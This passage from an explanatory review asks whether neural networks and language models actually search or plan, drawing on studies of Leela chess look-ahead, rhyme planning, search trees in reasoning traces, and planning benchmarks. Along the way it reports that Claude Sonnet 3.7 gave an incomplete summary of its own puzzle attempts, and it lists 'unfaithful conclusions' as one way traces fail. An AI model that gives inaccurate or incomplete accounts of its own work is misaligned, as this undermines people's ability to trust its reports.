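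Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the final output replaced the right move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. When they altered the network's activity to counter this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Leela can therefore compute a winning line and still output another move, so a wrong answer or a low estimate of winning doesn't rule out look-ahead. Look-ahead is one influence on Leela's choice, and a learned habit can override it.

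### One line or several?

Jenner's team chose the term "look-ahead" because each of their puzzles has one clearly best line. They showed that Leela represents moves along that line, but they didn't test whether it compares the line with others, which Jenner calls an important ingredient of search. A network could examine only one promising line and switch to a safe-looking move if that line fails. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

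Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for evidence that the chess network Leela considers a second line of moves in 609 puzzles. Altering the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the first move of the other, and Cruz concludes that the network considers both. We would expect this effect if Leela compared the two lines, but it could also occur if two learned patterns each raised the probability of their own first move and the alteration weakened one of them. More direct evidence of a comparison would require finding where the network represents how good each line is.

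Cruz also found that Leela looks ahead more than three moves. Information about the fifth move affected its choice in most types of puzzle, and a probe could still detect a little information about the seventh. The head in the twelfth layer also mattered at these distances, which suggests that Leela reuses some of the same components. But different heads mattered depending on whether the opponent captures the moved piece and whether the line ends in checkmate, which would be unexpected if Leela used a general search procedure.

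A chess search has to consider the opponent's replies, and probes found some information about them in Leela. But patching the square of a reply had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Jenner's team suggested that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Leela is not a language model, and look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess. The best-known evidence about language models comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised most of the second line and looked for a rhyme at the end, or picked the rhyme first.

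The researchers built an approximation of the model that is easier to interpret. It breaks the model's activity down into *features*, which are patterns of activity that each tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

They then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, and it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. When they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the next line ended with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, intervening anywhere other than the line break had no such effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed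 some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Outsiders can't reproduce these experiments because Claude's weights are private, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and used the difference to push the model from one rhyme towards the other. They applied this push at only one token.

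After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers pushed it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The push worked on all the models, though less well on a few that rhyme poorly. To check that the middle of a line prepares for its ending, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model complete the rest. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance.

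In most of the models, the push worked well only on the last word of the first line. There it may have changed the model's record of how that line sounded, and the model may have worked out the rhyme later. Two of the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, also responded clearly to a push at the line break, which fits better with a stored plan.

Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers begin with different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". When they pushed a model towards the second answer at the end of the question, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This happened in all 23 models, so some information about the noun was present at least one word before the models wrote it.

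Planning a rhyme differs from the search in the jug puzzle. The model seems to hold several candidate words and settle on one, but many lines can lead naturally to "rabbit", so it rarely has to check whether a path exists. A player who decides to finish with 4 litres in the large jug still has to find six moves, each of which depends on the last. The model picks a subgoal and writes towards it, but the experiments don't show it following each candidate through a series of states and rejecting the ones that fail.

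Another example from the Anthropic study comes closer to comparing explanations. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for. It didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, but features for it became active, as did features for diseases of the bile system. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it switched to loss of appetite, which is common in bile system diseases. So the model had an alternative available, and its answer depended on which features were stronger. But this is one prompt, and each diagnosis is only a step away from its symptoms.

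### What would count as finding search?

Researchers who find no search in a network may have looked for the wrong thing. NicholasKees and janus note that familiar search programs generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to improve the next candidates. In chess, a learned search might instead look for threats that every good plan must deal with, and never represent a complete sequence of moves. It might also store candidates in a compressed form that a probe trained on ordinary chess concepts can't read.

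A researcher may want to know whether a network compares options, but a simple probe can only show whether the network represents options in a form the probe can detect. A negative result would be more informative if researchers first tried the same method on a network known to search, such as one built by hand. If the method fails to detect search there, its failure on another network means little.

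A broader definition doesn't solve the problem. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a later forum post, tries to cover every kind of search by defining it roughly as a process that generates sets of actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly updates them, and ends by choosing an action. The author considers this broad enough but useless for recognising search in a network. By this definition, even a thermostat could count as searching over the options "up" and "down".

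The post suggests looking for the parts of a search instead, such as generating, evaluating, comparing or eliminating options. These are easier to define, and they let us describe the evidence more precisely. Claude 3.5 Haiku generates candidate rhymes and selects one. Brinkmann's network joins pieces of a path but has no options to evaluate. Leela represents future moves and may hold more than one line, but nobody has shown where it scores each line and compares the scores. Researchers looked for such scores in the Sokoban network described earlier and didn't find them.

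The post's author came to doubt that looking for search in networks is worthwhile. Many safety researchers hope it will reveal what goal a model is pursuing, and the author's main reason for doubt is that it may not. This matters less for the question of whether a model reasons by searching, because finding that it compares options would be informative even if its goal remained unclear.

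## Do models act on the search they write out?

A reasoning model writes down some of its options, so researchers can read those instead of inferring them from its internal activity. But the model could write out a whole search and still choose its answer in some other way.

### A four-in-a-row tournament

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Models are less likely to play this game from memory than chess or Go, which are very common in training data. Every pair of models played four times, for a total of 1,404 games.

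Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the other 14. These produced 9,696 complete *traces*, each being the chain of thought that a model writes before one answer.

The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered, the second contains the opponent's replies, and so on. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly 75% of the time. When the two trees differed, it was typically by a single node.

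The deepest line in a trace was 1.78 plies long on average, where a *ply* is one move by one player. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study put human players of the same game at between 4 and 6 plies, with experts looking further ahead. This comparison is rough because the earlier study had to infer depth from the moves people played. The figure for language models may also be too low, because GPT-5 had instructions to leave out any square the trace didn't identify explicitly. A remark such as "they have no good answer to this" would add nothing to the tree, even if the model had considered several answers.

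Models with bigger search trees won more often. The researchers then predicted win rates from both depth and breadth, where breadth is the number of first moves a model considers. Breadth was a significant predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth was not (−0.015, p = 0.82). Depth could still have a modest benefit, because there were only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

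### Two ways to use the same tree

A model that writes out the opponent's reply may not take it into account when choosing a move. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing rules for choosing a move from the search tree in a model's trace.

All the rules use the same heuristic, h, to score a position. It gives points for pieces near the centre and for lines that could still become four in a row, and subtracts the opponent's points. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each model. One of the fitted numbers sets the weight of threats by the player about to move, relative to the other player's.

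The *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming each player picks the move that is best for them. The *myopic* rule scores only the positions right after the first move. Here is an invented tree in which the two rules give different results. It covers three moves (the model's first, the opponent's reply and the model's next), and higher scores are better for the model.

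| First move | Score right after it | What the trace considers next | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | replies scoring −6 and 4 | −6 |
| B | 2 | one reply scoring 0, after which the model can reach 3 or 1; another reply scoring 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | nothing | 1 |

Move A might make three in a row but let the opponent block it and create two threats at once. The myopic rule picks A because its immediate score of 5 is the highest. The full-tree rule assumes the opponent would answer A with the reply worth −6. After B, the opponent can choose between a reply worth 4 and one that lets the model reach a score of 3, so B is worth 3 and is the best move.

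The researchers made each move's probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value. Move A then has a 94% chance under the myopic rule and about a 0.01% chance under the full-tree rule. If a model plays A in many positions like this, the myopic rule describes that model much better.

A third rule, the *discount* rule, mixes the two. The value of a position s that has children in the tree is

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (value of the best child for the player to move).

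With γ = 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule. In the example, it picks A when γ is below about 0.30 and B when γ is higher.

For 13 of the 14 models, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. The other model produced too few usable trees to compare the rules. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study of people, a rule that used the tree predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

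These results need careful interpretation because the myopic rule can still guard against the opponent's next move. A player with three in a row and an open fourth cell can win on the next move, so a heuristic that heavily penalises an opponent's open threes can avoid immediate losses without considering any replies. This is amortised search, since the pattern stores what a short search would find. Chen and colleagues found that models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

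The trees are also uneven in depth. In the 140 hand-transcribed traces, the person marked 800 first moves but only 186 replies to them. The full-tree rule therefore often compares a position after the opponent's reply with one before it, like C in the table. A reply usually makes a position look worse for the model. If models explore the moves they rate highest more thoroughly than others, the full-tree rule would tend to score those moves too low. The fitted weights may correct some of this bias, but what remains could still make deep nodes look less useful than they are.

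The researchers checked whether their choice of patterns had favoured the myopic rule. They refitted everything with a heuristic that counts every mix of pieces in each line of four cells. The myopic rule still fitted all 13 models better. But γ was now 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI) at high reasoning effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, so these models may have used deeper nodes to some extent.

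### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict a model's choices without describing how the model makes them. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of three models' traces, gave each model its edited trace, and asked it to choose again immediately. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision so the model couldn't copy its answer.

This table shows how often each model's move changed. The last column is a control, where the researchers made the same edits to the largest branch the model had *not* chosen.

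| Edit, besides removing the final decision | Branch of the chosen move | Largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| remove the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| put back paragraphs that simulate only the model's first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| also put back paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. Deleting all the text about the chosen move changed the move far more often than deleting another branch did, so that text clearly affects the choice. But once the paragraphs about first moves were restored, the paragraphs about replies made hardly any difference.

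The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "(2,4) looks strong", that the model may have reached by examining replies a few lines earlier. When the researchers put that verdict back, they may also have restored the result of the deeper search. The deep text could have shaped what the model wrote next and become unnecessary by the time of the final choice. To find out, an experimenter would have to delete each piece of deep analysis as soon as the model wrote it, then let the model continue without it.

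Another useful experiment would change the comparison instead of deleting it. An experimenter could insert a false but plausible refutation of the chosen move, two plies deep, and see whether the model abandons the move. This would test for one sign of search from the first section, which is that a solver switches to an option it had rejected if someone makes that option look better.

### What a trace leaves out

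On 40% to 68% of turns, depending on the model, the player chose the same move even after the whole branch exploring it was removed. The player may have relied on its notes about threats, which come at the start of the trace, or recognised the move in a forward pass, as Leela often does in chess. Either way, the branch was not the only computation that could have led to the move.

Researchers also use search trees to describe a trace, but the model doesn't necessarily store one. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper, draws such trees to analyse written reasoning but calls them purely a notational device, because the model only adds to the text already written. So a trace can leave out computation that matters and include text that doesn't. It is evidence about how a model chose, but experiments like the deletions above are needed to show how strong that evidence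 is.

Even this evidence is missing for the 13 models that gave only summaries. All the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

### More search still helps

If models ignored everything they wrote, longer reasoning wouldn't improve their play. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it wrote larger trees and won more games. They take this as causal evidence that search effort improves performance. But the higher setting may also give the model more room to read the board and look for threats, so the result is evidence only that more reasoning effort helps.

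A model can benefit from more search without looking further ahead. If it considers eight first moves instead of three, the best move is more likely to be among them, and even a crude evaluation may pick it out. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which ones they considered helped a lot in predicting the choice, so these models had made much of the choice before they compared any moves.

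Training may encourage this kind of search. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracked the written searches of networks with 20 million and 50 million parameters during reinforcement learning. The search trees became broader, but their maximum depth stayed about the same. The networks got better at mentioning the right move and at choosing the best move they had considered, but they still struggled with continuations that needed a deeper search.

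Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, studied traces from Go problems in which the player has to save or capture a group of stones. They gave models each problem once with four possible first moves to choose from and once without any options. On the easiest problems, Kimi-K2.5, an open model, solved 52% with the options and 28% without them. In failed attempts, the model often didn't mention the right move in its trace, or mentioned it but spent most of its effort on other moves.

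The better models concentrated on a few candidates and followed them up, while weaker ones spread their effort over many wrong moves. This is consistent with the benefit of breadth in four-in-a-row, because considering more moves helps mainly by including the right one. After that, time spent on other moves is often wasted.

Bai and colleagues combine these patterns into a search-efficiency score, which tracks accuracy more closely than a measure based on the number of tokens. However, a model scores well by finding the right move early and writing mostly about it. A model that recognised the answer at sight and discussed nothing else would score extremely well, so a high score may mean that the model hardly needed to search.

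### Wandering through the possibilities

A trace can also fail as a search before the model makes its choice. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander through a state space instead of covering it systematically. They set three conditions for a systematic exploration:

- *validity*: every step follows the rules of the problem
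- *effectiveness*: the exploration reaches at least one goal
- *necessity*: every state it visits helps to reach a goal or rule out a dead end

They catalogue eight ways in which traces go wrong.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| boundary violation | leaves the problem's state space, for example by using a number twice when the rules forbid it |
| procedure omission | skips part of the space or stops too early |
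| incorrect backtracking | goes back to the wrong earlier state |
| state revisitation | explores a state again without learning anything new |
| infinite self-loop | repeats the same steps until it runs out of tokens |
| state staleness | works from a state that an earlier step has changed |
| execution error | gets a calculation or lookup wrong |
| unfaithful conclusion | gives an answer that doesn't match its own trace |

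One task is to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, using each number once. One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). When Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked afterwards to summarise its many attempts at this kind of puzzle, it mentioned only a few.

The three conditions are too strict to define search in general. They rule out breadth-first search in the jug puzzle, which examines (3, 0) and then (0, 5), because no single move leads from one to the other. They also rule out a search that correctly shows a problem has no solution, because it never reaches a goal. The conditions fit a depth-first search that backtracks along its own path, and the list of failures is more useful than the definition.

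Lu and colleagues also calculate how quickly occasional omissions add up. Suppose a problem takes d two-way decisions and has m solutions. At each decision, the solver has a probability q of not skipping a branch it needs. With plenty of time, its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

If the solver skips a needed branch 10% of the time, so that q = 0.9, the formula gives these results.

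| Depth, d | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 15% |

With ten solutions, performance looks almost perfect up to a depth of 10 and then collapses, so someone who tested the solver only on shallow problems would think it searched reliably. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but solutions often lie in the same branch. The true success rate would then be lower, because one omission can lose several solutions at once. But a solver that checks its coverage and returns to what it missed could do better.

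The researchers tested for this decline by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. As the number of orderings grew, the models found a smaller proportion of them. The proportion fell faster for the smaller models, but it eventually fell even for OpenAI's o3. This fits the account of wandering, though most searches don't need a complete list. The open models that the researchers ran themselves also had a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, which could cut off a long list. All six models are from 2025 or earlier.

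Backtracking often doesn't amount to systematic search either. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), an untrained model attempted Blocks World problems, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. It backtracked 114 times per problem on average and solved none. Training only on correct solutions raised its success rate to 29%, with almost no backtracking. Training that included corrections raised it to 50%, with about 4.5 backtracks per problem. The study classed only 14% of these backtracks as perfect, so even imperfect recovery from mistakes can help a lot.

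### Recording where each step came from

Models may use their written searches badly because the text is hard to follow. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a grid with walls. The search starts at (7, 6), moves up to (6, 6) and then (5, 6), and finds a wall to the left. The next line of the trace is a move left to (6, 5). That move has to start from (6, 6), so the search must have gone back there, but the reader has to infer this.

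The researchers gave each line a *parent pointer*, a number identifying the earlier state that the new step starts from. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on written best-first searches with and without these pointers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and slightly penalize each extra state expanded.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the same language model as a heuristic for an ordinary best-first search program. This version received only the current state, a possible move and the goal, while the program kept track of the search tree. The model that wrote out its own search had everything it had tried so far in its input, which should have been an advantage.

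Each cell in this table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of states expanded.

| Method after reinforcement learning | Blocks World | Grid navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| search program with learned heuristic | 99.8%, 8.6 | 100%, 17.0 | 99.1%, 64.1 |
| written search without pointers | 97.3%, 8.3 | 94.9%, 14.8 | 85.9%, 63.5 |
| written search with pointers | 100%, 7.3 | 100%, 14.3 | 89.6%, 52.8 |

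Seeing the whole history didn't make the model more reliable than the program when it had no pointers. With pointers, it solved every problem in the first two tasks and expanded fewer states than the program. It still fell behind in Sokoban, where the program had the advantage of computing each new state exactly, while the model had to write it out. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the model's success rate rose to 98.9%, with 54.7 expansions.

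A model can search successfully and still fail to use the result. In 71% to 94% of failures by the model without pointers, depending on the task, the trace contained a route to the goal, but the model then wrote a wrong plan. Clearer records make this less common. In Sokoban, pointers reduced the share from 71% to 45%.

Kang and colleagues tested only one small model, on tasks with exact states and a fixed notation for writing them. *Trace as State* (2026) suggests that larger models don't fully use their traces either. It had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2 answer questions about long inputs, including graphs, and then had each model reread the input along with its own trace. In 26 of 27 comparisons, scores were higher when the trace came before the input than when it came after. A language model reads from left to right, so it can use its earlier reasoning to interpret a graph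 only if that reasoning comes first.

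## How do current models compare with planning programs as problems grow?

A trace is uncertain evidence of how a model chose its plan, but checking whether the plan works is easy. The model's results can also be compared with those of *planners*, which are ordinary programs that search for plans. A planner reads a problem's actions, start state and goal, and usually works out a heuristic from them. Problems are usually described in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists, for each action, the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts that the action changes. Another program, a validator, can then carry out a proposed plan one action at a time, and reject it if an action is illegal or the last state doesn't satisfy the goal.

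### Early failures and renamed blocks

For several years, language models did badly at even small planning problems. *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used set of planning tests for them, includes Blocks World. The standard test has 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. PlanBench also has *obfuscated tasks*, which replace the meaningful names with misleading English words in one version and random strings in another. The states and moves stay the same, so renaming makes no difference to a planner.

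*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of the 600 problems in which misleading words replaced the original names, and one of those in which random strings did. GPT-4 solved 26 of the problems with misleading words and 12 of those with random strings. *PlanBench* concludes that the models' successes on the original problems probably came from pattern matching, because a model that was reasoning should still solve the problems after the names change.

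By 2024, the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems with their normal names, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Then o1-preview solved 97.8%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that it solved 52.8% of the problems when the names were misleading words and 37.3% when they were a new set of random strings.

The obfuscated wording may have caused some of the earlier failures. In the version with misleading words, one object can "feast" another, and "pain object" is a fact about the world. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* objects in a footnote that this conflicts with normal English usage, which is what language models have learned best, and that the random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to people too. The post still treated the obfuscated tasks as the strongest evidence that larger models wouldn't fix the problem.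 After the o1-preview results, eggsyntax added a note that they should make us significantly more inclined to think language models can reason in general.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names alone. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocks World problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless tokens each time.

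| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Renaming didn't change the shortest plan for any problem, so the names caused the fall from 27 solved problems to 16. With only 40 problems, the smaller differences between rows mean little. The extra failures were badly formed actions and actions that were illegal in the current state, which suggests that renaming impaired the model's use of the rules more than its search. The model also had little room to reason in writing, because the prompt limited its answer to the final plan and to 2,048 tokens.

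What is hard for a planner can also differ in other ways from what is hard for a model. Debnath and colleagues tested a relaxation heuristic that ignores anything an action would undo. Its ranking of problems closely matched their ranking by shortest plan length, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. But Qwen solved almost no problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, whether they were structurally easy or hard.

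### New tasks from a planning competition

Five blocks is a very small problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much larger ones in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first released the study in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the chance that a model had seen a task in training. The Blocks World tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

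Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A validator checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's track for finding plans that are good but not necessarily the shortest.

The table gives two scores for each language model, the first with normal names and the second with random strings. Each domain has 45 tasks.

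| Domain | What the solver has to do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21, 12 | 34, 31 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 38, 33 | 44, 40 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 21 | 10, 3 | 25, 18 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35, 28 | 36, 35 |
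| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 14, 10 | 16, 15 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15, 7 | 15, 14 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45, 38 | 45, 44 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27, 21 | 30, 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 205, 152 | 245, 231 |

When tasks used normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more than the best planner. GPT-5 was level with LAMA, a common baseline planner that solved 204. Progress has been fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

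Gemini's lead comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. In Rovers, the planner solved almost twice as many as Gemini.

The 11-task lead could also be partly luck. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with normal names. Meaningless names seem unlikely to help, so with only one attempt per task, the score in each domain probably varies by several tasks through chance. The results support calling Gemini competitive with strong planners on these tasks, but not a firm ranking.

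Replacing the names with random strings reduced the number of tasks Gemini solved by 14, compared with 53 for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. GPT-4.1 solved none of the 20 tasks it had solved with the original names. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were meaningless, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's traces show that it often recognised an obfuscated domain from its structure, for example identifying a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban. It did so consistently in Blocks World, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. Gemini lost seven tasks to renaming in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the unrecognised ones. If its success depended on recognising familiar problems, renaming should have hurt it more in the unrecognised domains. So recognition doesn't seem to explain why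 the drop was small, though a model could still benefit from familiar patterns without naming the domain.

Models can also now produce very long valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 in Miconic had 1,729.

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The tasks also come from the competition's Learning Track, where entrants can learn from practice problems in each domain. These planners had no such practice, while the language models were probably trained on a great deal of text about Blocks World and Sokoban. The comparison accepted any valid plan, regardless of length, but Corrêa and colleagues say that planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

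### Solving a task without searching

A valid plan for 477 blocks doesn't require an enormous search, because one fixed strategy always works in Blocks World. The strategy is to put every block on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. For example, to turn the stacks C-B-A and E-D (written from bottom to top) into the single stack C-B-D-A-E, it moves A, B and D to the table, then stacks B, D, A and E on C in that order.

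| Move | Stacks afterwards |
|---|---|
| A to the table | C-B, E-D, A |
| B to the table | C, B, E-D, A |
| D to the table | C, B, E, D, A |
| B onto C | C-B, E, D, A |
| D onto B | C-B-D, E, A |
| A onto D | C-B-D-A, E |
| E onto A | C-B-D-A-E |

This plan takes seven moves. The shortest plan takes four: A to the table, D onto B, A onto D, and E onto A. To find it, a solver has to detect that B is already in the right place.

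The fixed strategy never compares two options, and it moves each block at most twice. Five blocks can form 501 arrangements and ten can form about 59 million, but the strategy needs at most 20 moves for ten blocks and 954 moves for 477 blocks. A breadth-first search would soon run out of memory, while a solver that uses the strategy only has to keep track of the stacks.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used this strategy in its traces. The strategy is sensible, and people would probably use it too, but like the recipe for two jugs in the first section, it lets a solver succeed on problems of any size without exploring alternatives. We can't tell from the results whether Gemini worked out the strategy from the rules or remembered it.

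The domains where Gemini beat the planner by the most seem to have simple strategies too. In Spanner, a solver can pick up every spanner before it goes to the gate. In Childsnack, it can make the sandwiches for children with allergies first, so that it doesn't use up the safe ingredients on the other children. Sokoban is a better test of search because one wrong push can make a task unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks and the planner solved 22, so Gemini can solve some problems that have no obvious fixed strategy, but fewer than the planner can.

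Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more one-sided result in *SafeGen-LLM*. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocks World and all 48 in Grippers, where a robot with two grippers carries objects to a target room. With 300 seconds per problem, a planner called OPTIC solved 22 in Blocks World and 31 in Grippers, and another, Fast Downward, solved 13 and 7. Fan and colleagues chose very complex problems to strain the planners. Both domains can be solved with a fixed strategy. In Grippers, for example, the robot can deliver one object and go back for the next.

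The planner's settings could also matter a lot. Fast Downward offers many search methods, and those that guarantee a shortest plan are usually much slower than those that accept any plan. Fan and colleagues don't specify which method they used or how much memory the planner had. LAMA, which runs on Fast Downward, solved 28 of the 45 large Blocks World tasks in the competition-style test, although it was allowed six times as long. I therefore read the result as evidence that GPT-5.2 can write long plans reliably, not that it searches better than a well-configured planner.

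### When the fixed strategy stops working

Forbidding the strategy a solver would otherwise use can make it search. Suppose that in the example above, A may never touch the table. This rules out the first move of both earlier plans, and putting A on D doesn't help, because D then can't move. The shortest solution is to put D on the table, A on E, D on B, A on D, and E on A. The solver has to work out that it needs E as a temporary place for A and must clear E first.

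In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from such constraints. Their program finds a shortest plan for an ordinary problem, then adds constraints that make it harder but keep it solvable. In Blocks World, they measured how often o3 found a shortest plan.

| Constraints | o3's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

Across the benchmark's five domains, most models failed to find any valid plan, even one longer than necessary, for most problems with ten constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's traces and found some lookahead and backtracking, but R1 didn't keep several partial plans open at once. It tried to write one valid plan and then shorten it, which can miss the shortest plan if that plan starts differently.

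Adding constraints also makes the plans longer and gives the model more rules to remember, so the decline doesn't measure search alone. Some errors were simple, such as picking up a box that the player wasn't facing. The benchmark also favours planners, because it includes only problems for which a planner called SymK has already found a shortest plan. Still, the results suggest that success on ordinary Blocks World is a poor predictor of how a model will perform when its usual strategy is unavailable. The models tested, which included GPT-5, all date from 2025 or earlier.

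### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the best-known claim that reasoning models fail as problems grow. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested models on four puzzles whose size they could control, including Blocks World and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as spare space and never placing a disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

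On the easiest puzzles, models without long reasoning matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to almost zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but models began to fail at eight disks, which need 255. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines two of the puzzles, describes this as a sign that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

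Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities. Critics replied that many of the failures could have occurred because the tests required long answers, included impossible puzzles and didn't let the models write programs.

The objection about length is easiest to see in the Tower of Hanoi. A fixed strategy solves the puzzle by alternating between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. With three disks on peg A and peg C as the goal, the smallest disk goes to C, then B, then A, then C. In between, the middle disk has to go to B, the largest to C, and the middle one to C. A solver following this strategy never has to choose a move, but its answer roughly doubles in length with each extra disk. Even a small, constant error rate per move would therefore make accuracy seem to collapse suddenly as disks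 are added.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

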